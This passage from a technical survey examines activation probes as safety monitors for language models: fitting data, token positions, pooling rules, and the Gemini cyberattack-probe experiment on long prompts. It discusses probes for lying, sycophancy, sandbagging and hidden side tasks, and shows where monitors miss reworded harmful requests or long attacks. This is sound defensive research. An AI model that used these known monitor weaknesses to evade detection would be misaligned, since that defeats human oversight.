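For Llama-3.1-8B and BeaverTailsEval, this gives a range from 0.25 to 0.90. The probe might rank prompts quite well but have a badly placed threshold, or it might score the harmless prompt higher in most pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt. For Gemma-3-27B and ForbiddenQuestions, the range is 0 to 0.90. A badly placed threshold can't be the whole explanation there, because 10% of the harmless Dolly prompts scored above every HarmBench prompt. In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and fitting data, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly than of HarmBench. The probes clearly lost some of their ability to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones, but how much is unknown.

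*Latent Undertow* (2026) tested probes on each of 29 datasets after fitting them on the other 28. On one held-out dataset, all five probe designs had an accuracy below 3% at a fixed threshold, which the paper attributes to drift in the scale of the scores. AUROC within a dataset is available for only 7 of the 29, because the others do not contain both classes.

In one case, the ranking was clearly still informative even though the answers were no more accurate than guessing. Activation oracles are language models fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's hidden states. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) tested one on whether a model was being sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. The oracle's accuracy was 50%, because it tended to answer "No" to everything. Ranking the cases by how strongly it favoured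 "Yes" over "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83.

### Probes for correct answers

Stacey and colleagues avoid the threshold problem by using a score that depends only on how a probe orders the answers (1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Their framework, ProbeDrift, tests probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. They fitted over 2,000 probes, normally on 1,800 examples each, with fitting data that became less like the test data over five levels. The table compares the scores of middle-layer probes at each level with a baseline that needs no fitting, the probability that the model itself gave to its answer.

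| Fitting data | Llama-3.1-8B, short answers | Gemma-2-9B, short answers | Llama-3.1-8B, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Several other datasets, from the same task and others | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset from the same task | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets from a different task | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| One dataset from a different task | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
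| No fitting (answer probability) | 0.57 | 0.64 | −0.01 |

On short answers, probes in both models did worst when fitted on a single dataset from the same task. They did better when fitted on the same number of examples from several datasets for a different task. Matching the task may therefore help little if every example comes from one dataset. Stacey and colleagues warn that the five levels also differ in answer length, domain and difficulty, so their ranking may not hold elsewhere.

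The probe beat the baseline on Llama's short answers only when it was fitted and tested on the same dataset, and it never beat the baseline on Gemma's. On long answers the baseline was useless, and the probes were nearly useless when tested on a different dataset from the one they were fitted on, even though the hidden states still contained the information.

Some choices mattered much more on new data than on familiar data. In a smaller comparison averaged over both models, middle-layer probes scored 0.58 and last-layer probes 0.52 when tested on the dataset they were fitted on. After fitting on a different task, the scores were 0.25 and −0.05. Averaging over the answer's tokens also transferred better to a different task than using only the last token. More elaborate probe designs made little difference, although purely linear probes were sometimes less robust.

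The source of the labels can matter as much as the source of the texts. Stacey and colleagues labelled answers both with AlignScore, an automatic measure of agreement with a reference answer, and with a language model as judge. When they used AlignScore to evaluate probes on long answers from the fitting dataset, probes fitted on AlignScore labels scored 0.39 and probes fitted on the judge's labels scored −0.08. The texts were the same, so a different definition of a correct answer can cause a failure of this size on its own.

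### Would on-policy examples solve the problem?

A popular explanation for these failures is that probes are fitted on off-policy text, which the model did not produce on its own. A lie detector fitted on false statements that researchers wrote or told the model to say may learn to detect scripted text instead of lying.

The benchmark Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) tests detectors on lies that open-weight models produced themselves, and varies both the reason for lying and the subject of the lie. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) fitted probes on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B with 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a separate collection of lies, and tested them on four subsets of the benchmark. At the deeper of two layers, logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.84 on a game in which the model has to convince a user of something false about itself, but 0.13 on a subset in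 which models deny knowing how to do something hazardous. A probe fitted on half of the hazardous-knowledge subset reached 0.95 on the other half, but the comparison is not exact because that probe used hidden states from after a follow-up question.

*Did you lie?* (2026) reports noisy labels in this part of Liars' Bench, but random label errors pull AUROC towards 0.5, not far below it. Moustafa and colleagues think the model represents these denials in the opposite direction to plain fabrications. A simpler possibility is that every lie in the subset is a denial, so a probe that gives denials low scores for any reason would rank the lies last.

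Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tried the on-policy remedy in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They asked models a question neutrally, asked it again under pressure, and treated a contradiction as a possible lie. This gave them about 200,000 labelled examples across 12 settings, such as denying an ability or agreeing with a user's mistake. Their detectors were Gemma-3 models fine-tuned to answer whether they had lied, not activation probes. They fine-tuned the models on half of the lie types using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, and tested them on the other half.

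On the types included in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other types it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Combining more datasets did not help. The detectors transferred mainly between settings that looked alike. Training on one kind of denied ability helped with deliberately bad chess, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play.

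On-policy examples were therefore not enough. Testing whether they help at all would take a matched comparison with off-policy lies. The labels may also have been part of the problem, because about a quarter of them changed when GPT-5 reviewed them. A fine-tuned model could also fail where a probe would not. For example, Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model may have no access to the reason it gave an answer, in which case training could not teach it to report that reason.

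Bauer and colleagues ran something close to a matched comparison, though on activation oracles. In one of the oracle's training tasks, they replaced web text with reasoning that the studied model had written (on-policy text). The average score on their tests, adjusted so that chance is 0, rose from 0.244 to 0.274. Replacing the oracle's old question-and-answer data with better questions raised it to 0.310. The new questions were also about on-policy reasoning, so the two effects can't be fully separated, but the gain from on-policy text alone was small.

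There is also good evidence that probes fitted on off-policy text can work well on agents. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) fitted probes almost entirely on off-policy text and tested them on agents at work. Its dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of data, all of them off-policy for the largest Qwen model tested. The agents had a normal task, and in some runs they were also told to carry out a hidden side task. The best probes separated side-task steps from innocent ones with an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of environments and 0.980 on another. The strongest monitors that read only the text of the agent's actions reached 0.977 and 0.976.

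Most FIBS examples extend an existing conversation in which the assistant was honest or lied. They add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and the answer "Yes" or "No". The label applies only to this last answer. "Yes" is true after an honest answer and false after a lie, so neither the first answer nor the word "yes" predicts the label by itself.

They used a similar method when running the probe. After each action, they inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user had not asked for. They scored the hidden states once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", then subtracted one score from the other. Anything in the context that raises both scores equally cancels out, which should protect the probe against many score shifts.

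These numbers are impressive, but the agents misbehaved because they were told to. The researchers also set each alarm threshold using steps in the test where the agents did not misbehave, so the false positive rate in a new deployment could be quite different. They say false positives are likely to be a problem.

Lies that come from a model's training may be harder to detect than lies that a prompt asks for. According to the summary of *Did you lie?*, every detector based on hidden states or output probabilities did much worse on models trained to lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues got better results on eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, seven of them from that earlier work. Their AUROC was above 0.90 on five of the models and 0.63 on the worst. However, measuring how strongly each model favoured the answer that admitted the goal gave about the same median AUROC.

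### Probes that transferred

McKenzie and colleagues' probe for high-stakes conversations, which had an average AUROC above 0.91 on unfamiliar data, was also fitted on text that another model wrote. They first asked GPT-4o directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, but the results relied too much on a few telltale words. They then had GPT-4o invent situations and write messages for each one in varied tones, lengths, languages and styles. They removed examples that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous. They also trained a classifier on word counts and removed examples dominated by words like "minor" or "trivial".

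This did not remove every shortcut. The probe flagged a harmless message about fetching a food delivery through the emergency exit, and stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency". Phrases like "responsible money laundering" caused the opposite error, where the probe missed messages it should have flagged. The test was also easier than real traffic would be, because GPT-4o labelled both the fitting data and the test data, and the researchers dropped ambiguous cases from both. But people who checked a sample mostly agreed with GPT-4o's labels, so the probe is unlikely to have learned only GPT-4o's quirks.

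*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) reports a success in a much more artificial setting. Its prompts assign eight tasks to eight people or things, add a block of distracting text and then ask for one of the tasks. Models often name the wrong one. A probe on the hidden state at the end of the question predicts the right task, and the researchers treat disagreement between the probe and the model's answer as a sign of error. On the original kind of prompt, this method detected errors better than the model's confidence did, by an average of 0.12 AUROC across six models.

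They then kept the probe fixed and changed either the vocabulary, the distracting prose, or the amount of interference in the prompts. Under each change, the probe's AUROC stayed above that of the model's own confidence in all six models, by an average of 0.10. With two changes at once, the average advantage was about 0.07, and the probe did worse than the model's confidence in one model, OLMoE-1B-7B. The confidence baseline may also get worse on the new prompts, so these differences don't show that the probe's absolute AUROC held steady.

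Simulated data can also be good enough. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) compares probes fitted on agent runs in which the tools really ran with probes fitted on runs with invented tool responses. It measures partial AUROC, which covers only part of the range of false positive rates. In five of six comparisons, switching the type of training run changed partial AUROC by at most 0.012. In the sixth, where the training runs came from DeepSeek V4.1 and the test runs from another source, it fell from 0.926 to 0.897.

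The same work compared probes fitted on 325,469 examples from a single attack campaign with probes fitted on a mixture of 316,228 examples from that campaign, ordinary deployment and vendor datasets. The campaign examples alone were enough for detection on new runs from the same campaign, but the slightly smaller mixture improved detection elsewhere.

### What separates the successes from the failures

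Wang and colleagues took every harmless prompt in their fitting data from one collection and every harmful prompt from another, so anything that distinguishes the two collections, such as length or phrasing, predicts the label. The more successful projects broke this link. McKenzie and colleagues had one model write both classes in the same range of styles, the FIBS fitting data included the same reply as both true and false, and Ravulapalli and colleagues reassigned the tasks at random in every prompt. This is probably the most important difference between the more and less successful projects, but it can't be the only one, because correct and incorrect answers in ProbeDrift came from the same datasets and most of those probes still transferred badly.

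Studies disagree on whether it helps to fit a probe on varied examples. Variety helped in the cyber misuse work and, on short answers, in ProbeDrift. It did not help Hopkins and colleagues, and Moustafa and colleagues found that a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations was not the best data to fit on for any of their four subsets. These last two projects mixed a handful of lie types, with a few thousand examples or fewer per detector. FIBS has 28 families and an estimated label error rate of 0.74%. Its probes kept improving as the number of rows grew from about 3,000 to 153,000, but every sample drew on all 28 families, so this shows that more data helps when the collection is varied but does not test the effect of variety itself.

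Adding sources of examples may help only when they bring the fitting data closer to the new texts. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports uneven transfer from a curated set of harmful prompts to real chat conversations, and finds that the conversations lie farther from the examples that represent the fitting data. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on probes for high-stakes situations, harmful replies and instruction following.

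The choice of examples also depends on the property being probed. It is usually clear from the text whether a conversation is high-stakes, and many kinds of text express this in similar ways. But whether an answer is correct depends on what the model has learned about that particular question, so a correctness probe may need fitting data much closer to its application than a high-stakes probe does, regardless of who wrote the examples.

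### Choices for a builder

A builder can start by listing the features that vary in the texts the probe will meet, such as format, language, length and author, and then collect examples of both classes for each variant. If the harmful examples all share a format, the builder can rewrite harmless ones in that format. Whether a text is on-policy is another such feature. Hollinsworth and colleagues added off-policy rows to their on-policy families so that the probe could not use the origin of the text as a shortcut.

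Before a probe is fitted, a classifier trained on word counts can find examples whose labels are too easy to predict from their words. This classifier takes minutes to train and later serves as a baseline for the probe. The comparison is most informative on new datasets, where the classifier should fail but the probe should still work if it has learned more than word counts. For probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct, the baseline is the probability the model assigns to that answer.

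The builder should choose layers and other settings using whole datasets that the probe was not fitted on. If Stacey and colleagues had used random held-out examples from the fitting datasets, they would have seen only a small difference between the middle and last layers. The datasets used to choose settings need examples of both classes, or the builder will get figures like those for HarmBench. The final check, on the states the probe will be used on, needs another separate set of data.

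Labelled examples from the application help a lot, even in small numbers. McKenzie and colleagues improved their probe with 32 such examples, 16 from each class. Fitting the probe on synthetic data first and then continuing on the real examples worked slightly better than mixing the two. The synthetic data still helped when they had 256 real examples.

If real harmful examples are very scarce, the builder should not discard harmless ones to balance the classes. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested probes for spam and honesty and found that with 1 to 10 positive examples, using many negatives worked better on average than using equal numbers. Adding positives generated by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding too many made the probes worse.

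A second labeller should check a sample of the labels before anyone attributes poor transfer to the probe. Ambiguous examples can be left out of the fitting data, but the test data should include them if they occur in the application.

Finally, the builder has to decide how to handle texts that are far from anything in the fitting data. Stacey and colleagues measured how far each hidden state was from the fitting states. As the distance grew, they relied less on the probe and more on the model's answer probability. On Llama's short answers, this method scored 0.66 on familiar data and 0.57 to 0.61 on everything else, far better than the probe alone. It did not help on long answers, where the answer probability was no better than chance. The method puts the two scores on a common scale by ranking a whole batch of answers, so a live monitor would need another way to do this.

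## Reading the prompt, the answer or the last token

After choosing the texts, a builder must decide which of their tokens the probe uses. A conversation with an assistant model contains a system prompt, the user's request, a few template tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn, and the answer. Builders often fit a probe on one of these parts and run it on another, which can change how well the probe works and even which property it detects.

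### What each position contains

Attention only covers the current and earlier tokens, so a probe gives the same output for two texts on the tokens they share at the start. A hidden state also feeds the model's prediction of the next token. In the middle of a request, the next token is more of the user's text, but at the last token of the prompt it is the first word of the answer, so the state there has to contain whatever makes the model start with "Sure" or "I can't". Inside the answer, each state depends on the prompt and everything the model has written so far.

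Identical answers can therefore have different hidden states. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) fitted deception probes on Llama-3.1-8B, pairing the same true statement with a system prompt that called the assistant either honest or deceptive. One test set also had word-for-word identical answers in both classes, and only the situation in the system prompt made them honest or deceptive. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.992 on this set, although it used only answer tokens. On role-play dialogues, where the answers differed, no probe exceeded 0.706.

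Even tokens a few positions apart can carry different information. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the whole prompt, a few template tokens later. At each position they located one cluster of hidden states for harmful instructions that the model refused and another for harmless instructions that it accepted. The states grouped by harmfulness at the last instruction token, where harmful instructions that the model accepted tended to lie closer to the refused harmful ones. At the last template token, the states grouped by whether the model would refuse, and the accepted harmful instructions were closer to the accepted harmless ones.

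*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also reports that, of the adjacent positions checked, only the last instruction token showed the grouping by harmfulness. If the code that extracts hidden states is off by a few tokens, a probe meant to detect harmful requests could therefore detect refusals instead. The error would not show up on ordinary test prompts, because models refuse most harmful requests and accept most harmless ones.

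### Harmful requests and harmful answers

In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this difference in four models. They read hidden states from the middle of the prompt, its last token and the first token of the answer, and also averaged them over the first eight answer tokens. AI judges labelled each answer as harmful or not.

They fitted one kind of probe on separate collections labelled for harmful requests and refusals, and another directly on judged answers. For the answer positions, they fitted the first kind on eight-token continuations that the model wrote itself, then applied it to the opening tokens of the judged answers. The table shows the AUROC at each probe's best layer and position.

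| Model | Detecting harmful requests | Predicting harmful answers, fitted on separate collections | Predicting harmful answers, fitted on judged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.999 | 0.776 | 0.866 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.998 | 0.865 | 0.895 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.999 | 0.864 | 0.929 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.000 | 0.801 | 0.922 |

Fitting on judged answers helped in every model, by 0.03 to 0.12. The mismatch between short continuations and judged answers may explain part of this, but probably not much. A probe on the prompt never meets that mismatch, and in the three models with repeated runs it did about as well as one on the answer: switching from the best prompt position to the best answer position changed AUROC by between −0.003 and +0.009. The labels are a more likely cause, because only the second kind of probe learned from the outcome it had to predict. (In Gemma, reading the answer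 helped by 0.03 to 0.06, but that is a single run.)

These figures are probably too high. The test prompts contained item numbers that correlated with the labels, and for the probes fitted on judged answers, some requests appeared in both the fitting and test data. Li and colleagues later ran a cleaner study that held the item numbers constant and kept repeated requests in the same data split. They fitted new probes on the last prompt token, at one fixed layer, to predict whether the answer would be harmful. AUROC was 0.983 for Llama, 0.938 for Gemma, 0.899 for Mistral and 0.889 for Qwen.

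Those are good results, but AUROC over all requests flatters a probe of this kind. Llama gave 49 harmful answers to 1,000 requests, half of which were harmful. Suppose all 49 came from the harmful half, and take a probe that recognises harmful requests perfectly but orders them at random. Each request that led to a harmful answer then outranks all 500 harmless requests and, on average, half of the other 451 harmful ones, so

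$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{500 + 0.5 \times 451}{951} \approx 0.76.$$

The probe gets 0.76 without any information about how the model will respond. Comparing only harmful requests with each other is a better test, because this probe would then score 0.5. Li and colleagues did this and got 0.973 for Llama, 0.898 for Gemma, 0.850 for Qwen and 0.810 for Mistral, so their probes predict the answer and not just the request.

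In one example, a user asks for a graphic description of domestic violence and Llama declines. A probe fitted to detect harmful requests scored this case 0.998, while one fitted to predict harmful answers scored it 0.069. Both scores are right, because the request is harmful and the answer is not. The first probe would badly mislead a developer who wants to count harmful answers, however high its AUROC on requests.

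The prediction was also easier than it would be in normal use. Li and colleagues generated answers by always taking the most likely next token, so the prompt determined the answer. Most services sample tokens at random, so the same prompt can lead to a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. A probe on the prompt can then at best estimate how often each happens. Three of the models also gave only 42 to 52 harmful answers each.

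The study also does not show that its probes for predicting answers work on new data. Li and colleagues applied their frozen probes for harmful requests to prompts from an outside dataset and got an AUROC of 0.873 to 0.886, against 0.607 for a classifier based on word frequencies. They could not run the same test on the probes that predict answers because they had no labelled answers for those prompts.

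In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, Fomin, David and LeVi tested whether probes on the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B could predict if the model would continue an unsafe answer it had already begun. Probes identified the subject area of the prompt with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for predicting continuation reached 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points above always guessing the more common outcome. Probes fitted on one subject area and tested on another showed zero or negative transfer in five of six pairings.

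An AUROC of 0.801 is close to the lowest of the four that Li and colleagues got within harmful requests, so the two studies don't really conflict. Hidden states before an answer contain some information about the answer, but the directions that carry it may differ between subject areas.

Fomin and colleagues also tested a direction that separated a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from the original with an AUROC of 1.000. Its score never crossed the alarm threshold in the 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe text. The direction distinguished the two models, which is a different task from predicting what either will do next.

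### Relying on the last prompt token

The last prompt token is a convenient place for a guardrail probe because its state can reflect the whole prompt, and the score is calculated only once, before the model writes anything. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) examined such probes in three models. The probes were fitted on plainly worded harmful and harmless prompts. They caught about 95% of new harmful requests that were also plainly worded, but fewer when the same requests were reworded.

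| Share of prompts flagged | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, plain wording | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Harmful requests, altered wording | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

A lower threshold would catch more of the altered requests, but there is little room to lower it because the probes already flag a quarter to a third of the alarming-sounding but safe prompts in XSTest. Making the probes 16 times as wide raised detection by 6 points for Llama and less than 1 for Mistral, and lowered it by 8 for OLMo3.

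Doda then ran the same probes on every token of the prompts they had missed. In all 279 missed prompts where the original request could be located, the probe gave a high score at the request's tokens and a low one at the end. Taking the maximum score over all tokens caught every altered request but also flagged every XSTest prompt. For Llama, the maximum score on XSTest averaged 0.998, while the score at the last token averaged 0.229.

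This also weakens the evidence from the 279 prompts. If the probe scores some token highly in every harmless prompt, a high score at the harmful request is weak evidence by itself. Doda fitted the probe only on last tokens, so there is no known scale for its scores at other positions. A fair comparison would need the scores at the corresponding tokens of harmless requests.

Another of Doda's methods worked much better. It fits one simple statistical model to the sequences of hidden states in harmful requests and another to those in harmless ones, then compares how well each fits a new prompt. It caught 97% to 98% of the altered requests and flagged 6% to 15% of the XSTest prompts, although Doda had fitted it on the same plainly worded prompts. It differs from the probe in several ways, including that it was fitted on the tokens it later scores. Doda presents it as a diagnostic, not a finished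 detector.

Zhao and colleagues' results suggest a reason for the misses. If the end of the prompt mainly reflects whether the model is about to refuse, a harmful request it is about to accept should look harmless there. Some of the altered requests may be like this. Comparing the probe's misses with the model's refusals could test this explanation.

### Choosing how to pool

The best pooling rule depends on where in the text the evidence is. Bajwa and Poesio compared the mean, the last token and attention pooling, which learns how much weight to give each token. On unfamiliar data, probes for high-stakes conversations had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.77 when they used every token, while the two last-token probes had 0.69. This is plausible because any sentence in a conversation can reveal that the stakes are high.

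For sycophancy the order was reversed. The best probe used the last token and reached 0.879 on a new subject, while the two that used the mean did worst. Every reply in this dataset had the form "I believe the city of Bishkek is in Germany" and ended with either the user's false claim or the correct answer. Averaging over the reply mixes the one informative word with a dozen uninformative ones. Attention pooling, which put 38% of its weight on that word in one example, was among the better rules for both behaviours. Sycophancy in real conversations rarely has such a fixed form, so the advantage of the last token may be specific to this dataset.

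Other comparisons favour averaging. *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, 2025) reports that single-token methods did worse than averaging over the full answer. The paper's probes detected deception well in whole answers but poorly in individual statements. Stacey and colleagues also found that averaging transferred better to a different task.

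The choice of tokens sometimes makes little difference. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) fitted 2,000 deception probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the system prompts, statements, layers and selections of tokens. The selection of tokens explained 0.6% of the variation in performance, while the system prompt used to create honest and deceptive examples explained 70.6%. On Llama-3.3-70B the shares were 0.3% and 71.0%. But these percentages depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor, and the five selections of tokens were all close together: the first five or ten tokens of a short answer, all but the last five or ten, or the template tokens. The result doesn't cover probes moved from the request to the answer, or from a one-line fact to a page of reasoning.

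Pooling matters more when a monitor runs while the model is still writing. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, tested four pooling rules on answers that Qwen2.5-32B wrote. They first scored complete answers, then scored each answer as it unfolded and counted an alarm raised at any point.

| Pooling rule | AUROC on complete answers | Harmful answers caught during writing | Safe answers with a false alarm |
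|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.982 | 90.8% | 8.1% |
| Last token | 0.972 | 61.8% | 14.5% |
| Rolling window | 0.971 | 91.3% | 1.7% |
| Attention | 0.965 | 82.4% | 4.7% |

The pooling rules seem to perform similarly on complete answers, but during writing the last-token probe missed far more harmful answers and raised the most false alarms. In a complete answer the last token is the end of the text, but during writing it is whatever word the model has just produced, often in the middle of a sentence. A mean or a rolling window changes less from one token to the next. The problem is not limited to probes on hidden states, since a text classifier that Guan and colleagues fine-tuned on prompts and answers had an AUROC of 0.995 on complete answers but caught only 57.5% of harmful ones during writing. Long prompts cause further problems for every pooling rule, as the next section explains.

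### A reversed ranking

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested deception probes on Llama-3.3-70B. Their test cases included sandbagging (deliberately doing badly) on questions about dangerous knowledge. According to Natarajan and colleagues, a probe fitted on simple pairs of honest and deceptive instructions scored above 0.96 on data that included sandbagging.

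An independent researcher later ran the 70B model's texts through five smaller models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and fitted new probes on activations averaged over each answer. Probes fitted on role-play and tested on sandbagging had AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273, which means they usually ranked honest answers above deceptive ones in all five models. Reversing the sign of the scores would have given 0.73 to 0.84, but knowing to do that requires labelled sandbagging examples. Across all 30 combinations of a model, a dataset for fitting and a different dataset for testing, AUROC averaged 0.468, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 on held-out examples from the dataset used for fitting.

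The role-play answers are free dialogue, while the sandbagging answers contain reasoning, formatting tags and a multiple-choice answer, all of which are included in an average over the whole answer. In a follow-up on Llama-3.2-3B, the researcher therefore fitted one probe on the average over the whole answer and another on the average over its last four tokens. Each probe then scored 912 sandbagging answers twice, once as written and once with the answer replaced by a fixed sentence that gave only the chosen option.

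| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original answer | AUROC, fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The same change to the text helped one probe and hurt the other about equally. The difference between the two effects was 0.400 (95% interval 0.350 to 0.448). Before any text was replaced, one choice of tokens already gave a strongly reversed ranking, while another gave a ranking slightly better than chance.

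The experiment doesn't show that formatting caused the reversal, because the fixed sentence also removed the reasoning, which was the basis for labelling an answer as sandbagging. In earlier trials, removing only the tags made no meaningful difference. A question's source dataset alone predicts the labels with an AUROC of 0.946, so a probe might be ranking answers by subject rather than by deception, although the pattern also appeared within each source.

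The researcher lists further limits. The models were small and had not generated the answers they processed. The study reused data, and its follow-up tested one fixed sentence, which always put the chosen option near the end. The model used to confirm the result came from the same family as the one used to choose the four-token window. In an early trial on Gemma-2-9B, the fixed sentence barely changed the result for the whole answer. The interval also does not include the variation that refitting the probes would introduce. The reversal is therefore well established for these texts and models, but its cause is unknown, and it does not contradict the results on the 70B model.

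### What to state about tokens

A probe's layer and AUROC are hard to interpret without knowing which tokens were scored, so a report should name the part of the conversation used and anything left out of it. For deception, Bajwa and Poesio used only answer tokens, because the system prompt contained the word "honest" or "deceptive" and would have revealed the label. For high-stakes conversations, they used all turns but dropped the template tokens, which made up 53% of the tokens in a fitting example and were the same in both classes. Natarajan and colleagues dropped the last five answer tokens so that the probe could not learn whether the finished statement was true. The tests on small models included reasoning that the original sandbagging evaluation had excluded, which is another reason not to compare their results directly.

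The report should state the pooling rule for both fitting and use. If the monitor runs while the model is writing its answer, the report should give error rates for that situation, with the threshold based on the highest score each safe answer reaches at any point, as Guan and colleagues did.

It should also specify who wrote the text at those tokens and how it entered the model. In the follow-up on sandbagging, the code mistakenly started a new assistant message instead of continuing the existing one. Correcting this moved the whole-answer AUROC only from 0.221 to 0.218, but only running the check could show that the effect was this small.

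Finally, the report should state whether the label describes the request or the answer. If it describes the answer, the report should also give the AUROC among harmful requests alone, next to the overall AUROC.

A builder can also avoid some of these problems by always running the probe at the same position. Hollinsworth and colleagues scored agents by running the probe on a one-word reply to a fixed question. The text before the question still varies, but the probe always runs on the kind of token it was fitted on.

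## Using a probe fitted on short texts on long ones

A probe can score every token of a long text correctly and still misclassify the text, because pooling works differently as texts get longer. Suppose the 50 tokens of a harmful request score +2 each, all other tokens score −1, and the probe raises an alarm above 0. In a text of 100 tokens the mean is +0.5, so there is an alarm. In a text of 100,000 tokens the mean is about −1.0 and there is none. For a text of $n$ tokens that contains this request, the mean is

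$$\frac{50 \times 2 - (n - 50)}{n} = -1 + \frac{150}{n},$$

so the alarm already disappears at 150 tokens. Lowering the threshold isn't a practical fix. For the text of 100,000 tokens it would have to lie between −1 and −0.9985, and the means of ordinary long texts will usually differ from one another by more than that.

The maximum avoids this problem, because it is +2 however long the text is. But every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm is

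$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^n.$$

If each token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a high score, the chance that at least one does is 0.01% for 100 tokens and 59% for 900,000. Independence is a pessimistic assumption, since neighbouring tokens often get similar scores. If the same number of high-scoring tokens came in runs of ten, the chance over 900,000 tokens would be about 9%.

### The Gemini experiment

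Kramár and colleagues measured both errors on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using hidden states from halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. They fitted the probes on 3,175 examples, which included short attack prompts, short harmless prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks, but no long texts.

The separate validation set also contained only short ordinary prompts and short attacks. The researchers used it to choose the best of 100 random starting points for each type of probe and to set each probe's threshold. They picked the threshold with the lowest weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts and 5 for missed attacks.

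Only the test set had long prompts. The researchers made the harmless ones by adding code from related public repositories before or after real users' coding questions, until the prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They made long attacks in a similar way, with the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

A linear probe with mean pooling missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones. A probe with attention pooling missed 10.0% of short attacks and 87.9% of long ones. A probe that applied attention within short rolling windows missed 8.6% of short attacks and 3.0% of long ones, and it flagged 1.2% of the long ordinary prompts.

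These probes' miss rates on long attacks all correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 231, so the rolling-window probe seems to have missed 7. A difference of one or two percentage points between the better probes is only a few prompts.

### What each pooling rule corrects

Let $h_j$ be the hidden state of token $j$. The mean-pooled linear probe computes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot h_j$$

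and adds an offset. Every token counts equally, which makes the score stable but dilutes a short request in a long text.

Attention pooling tries to give relevant tokens more weight. The version in the Gemini study first passes each hidden state through a small neural network, which turns it into a shorter vector $y_j$. A learned vector $v$ gives the token's value and another learned vector $q$ determines its weight:

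$$\frac{\sum_j e^{q \cdot y_j}\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot y_j}}.$$

The probe computes this several times with different $q$ and $v$, each pair being called a head, and adds up the results.

Giving harmful tokens more weight delays dilution but doesn't prevent it. If the 50 harmful tokens in the first example each get 100 times the weight of an ordinary token, the alarm lasts until the text reaches about 10,000 tokens instead of 150. In a text of 900,000 tokens, they would need about 9,000 times the weight. Fitting on short texts does little to push the weight that high, because in a text of 100 tokens a factor of 100 already gives the harmful tokens 99% of the total weight.

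Maximum pooling removes the competition between tokens. Each head takes its single highest value, and the probe adds these up:

$$\sum_{\text{heads}} \max_j \,(v \cdot y_j).$$

Kramár and colleagues fitted a probe with attention pooling but took the maximum over tokens when they used it. The probe missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of the long ordinary prompts. One reason may be that fitting with a weighted average allows a few tokens in a harmless text to have high values as long as the average stays low.

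Fitting with the maximum as well reduced this false positive rate to 7.8%, probably because the fit then lowers the highest token score in each harmless text. However, the same design with 20 heads flagged 82% of long ordinary prompts and only 1.1% of short ones, so a test on short ordinary prompts would not have revealed the problem.

The rolling-window probe combines averaging and the maximum. It applies attention pooling to every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest result. For one head, this is

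$$\max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q \cdot y_j}\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q \cdot y_j}}.$$

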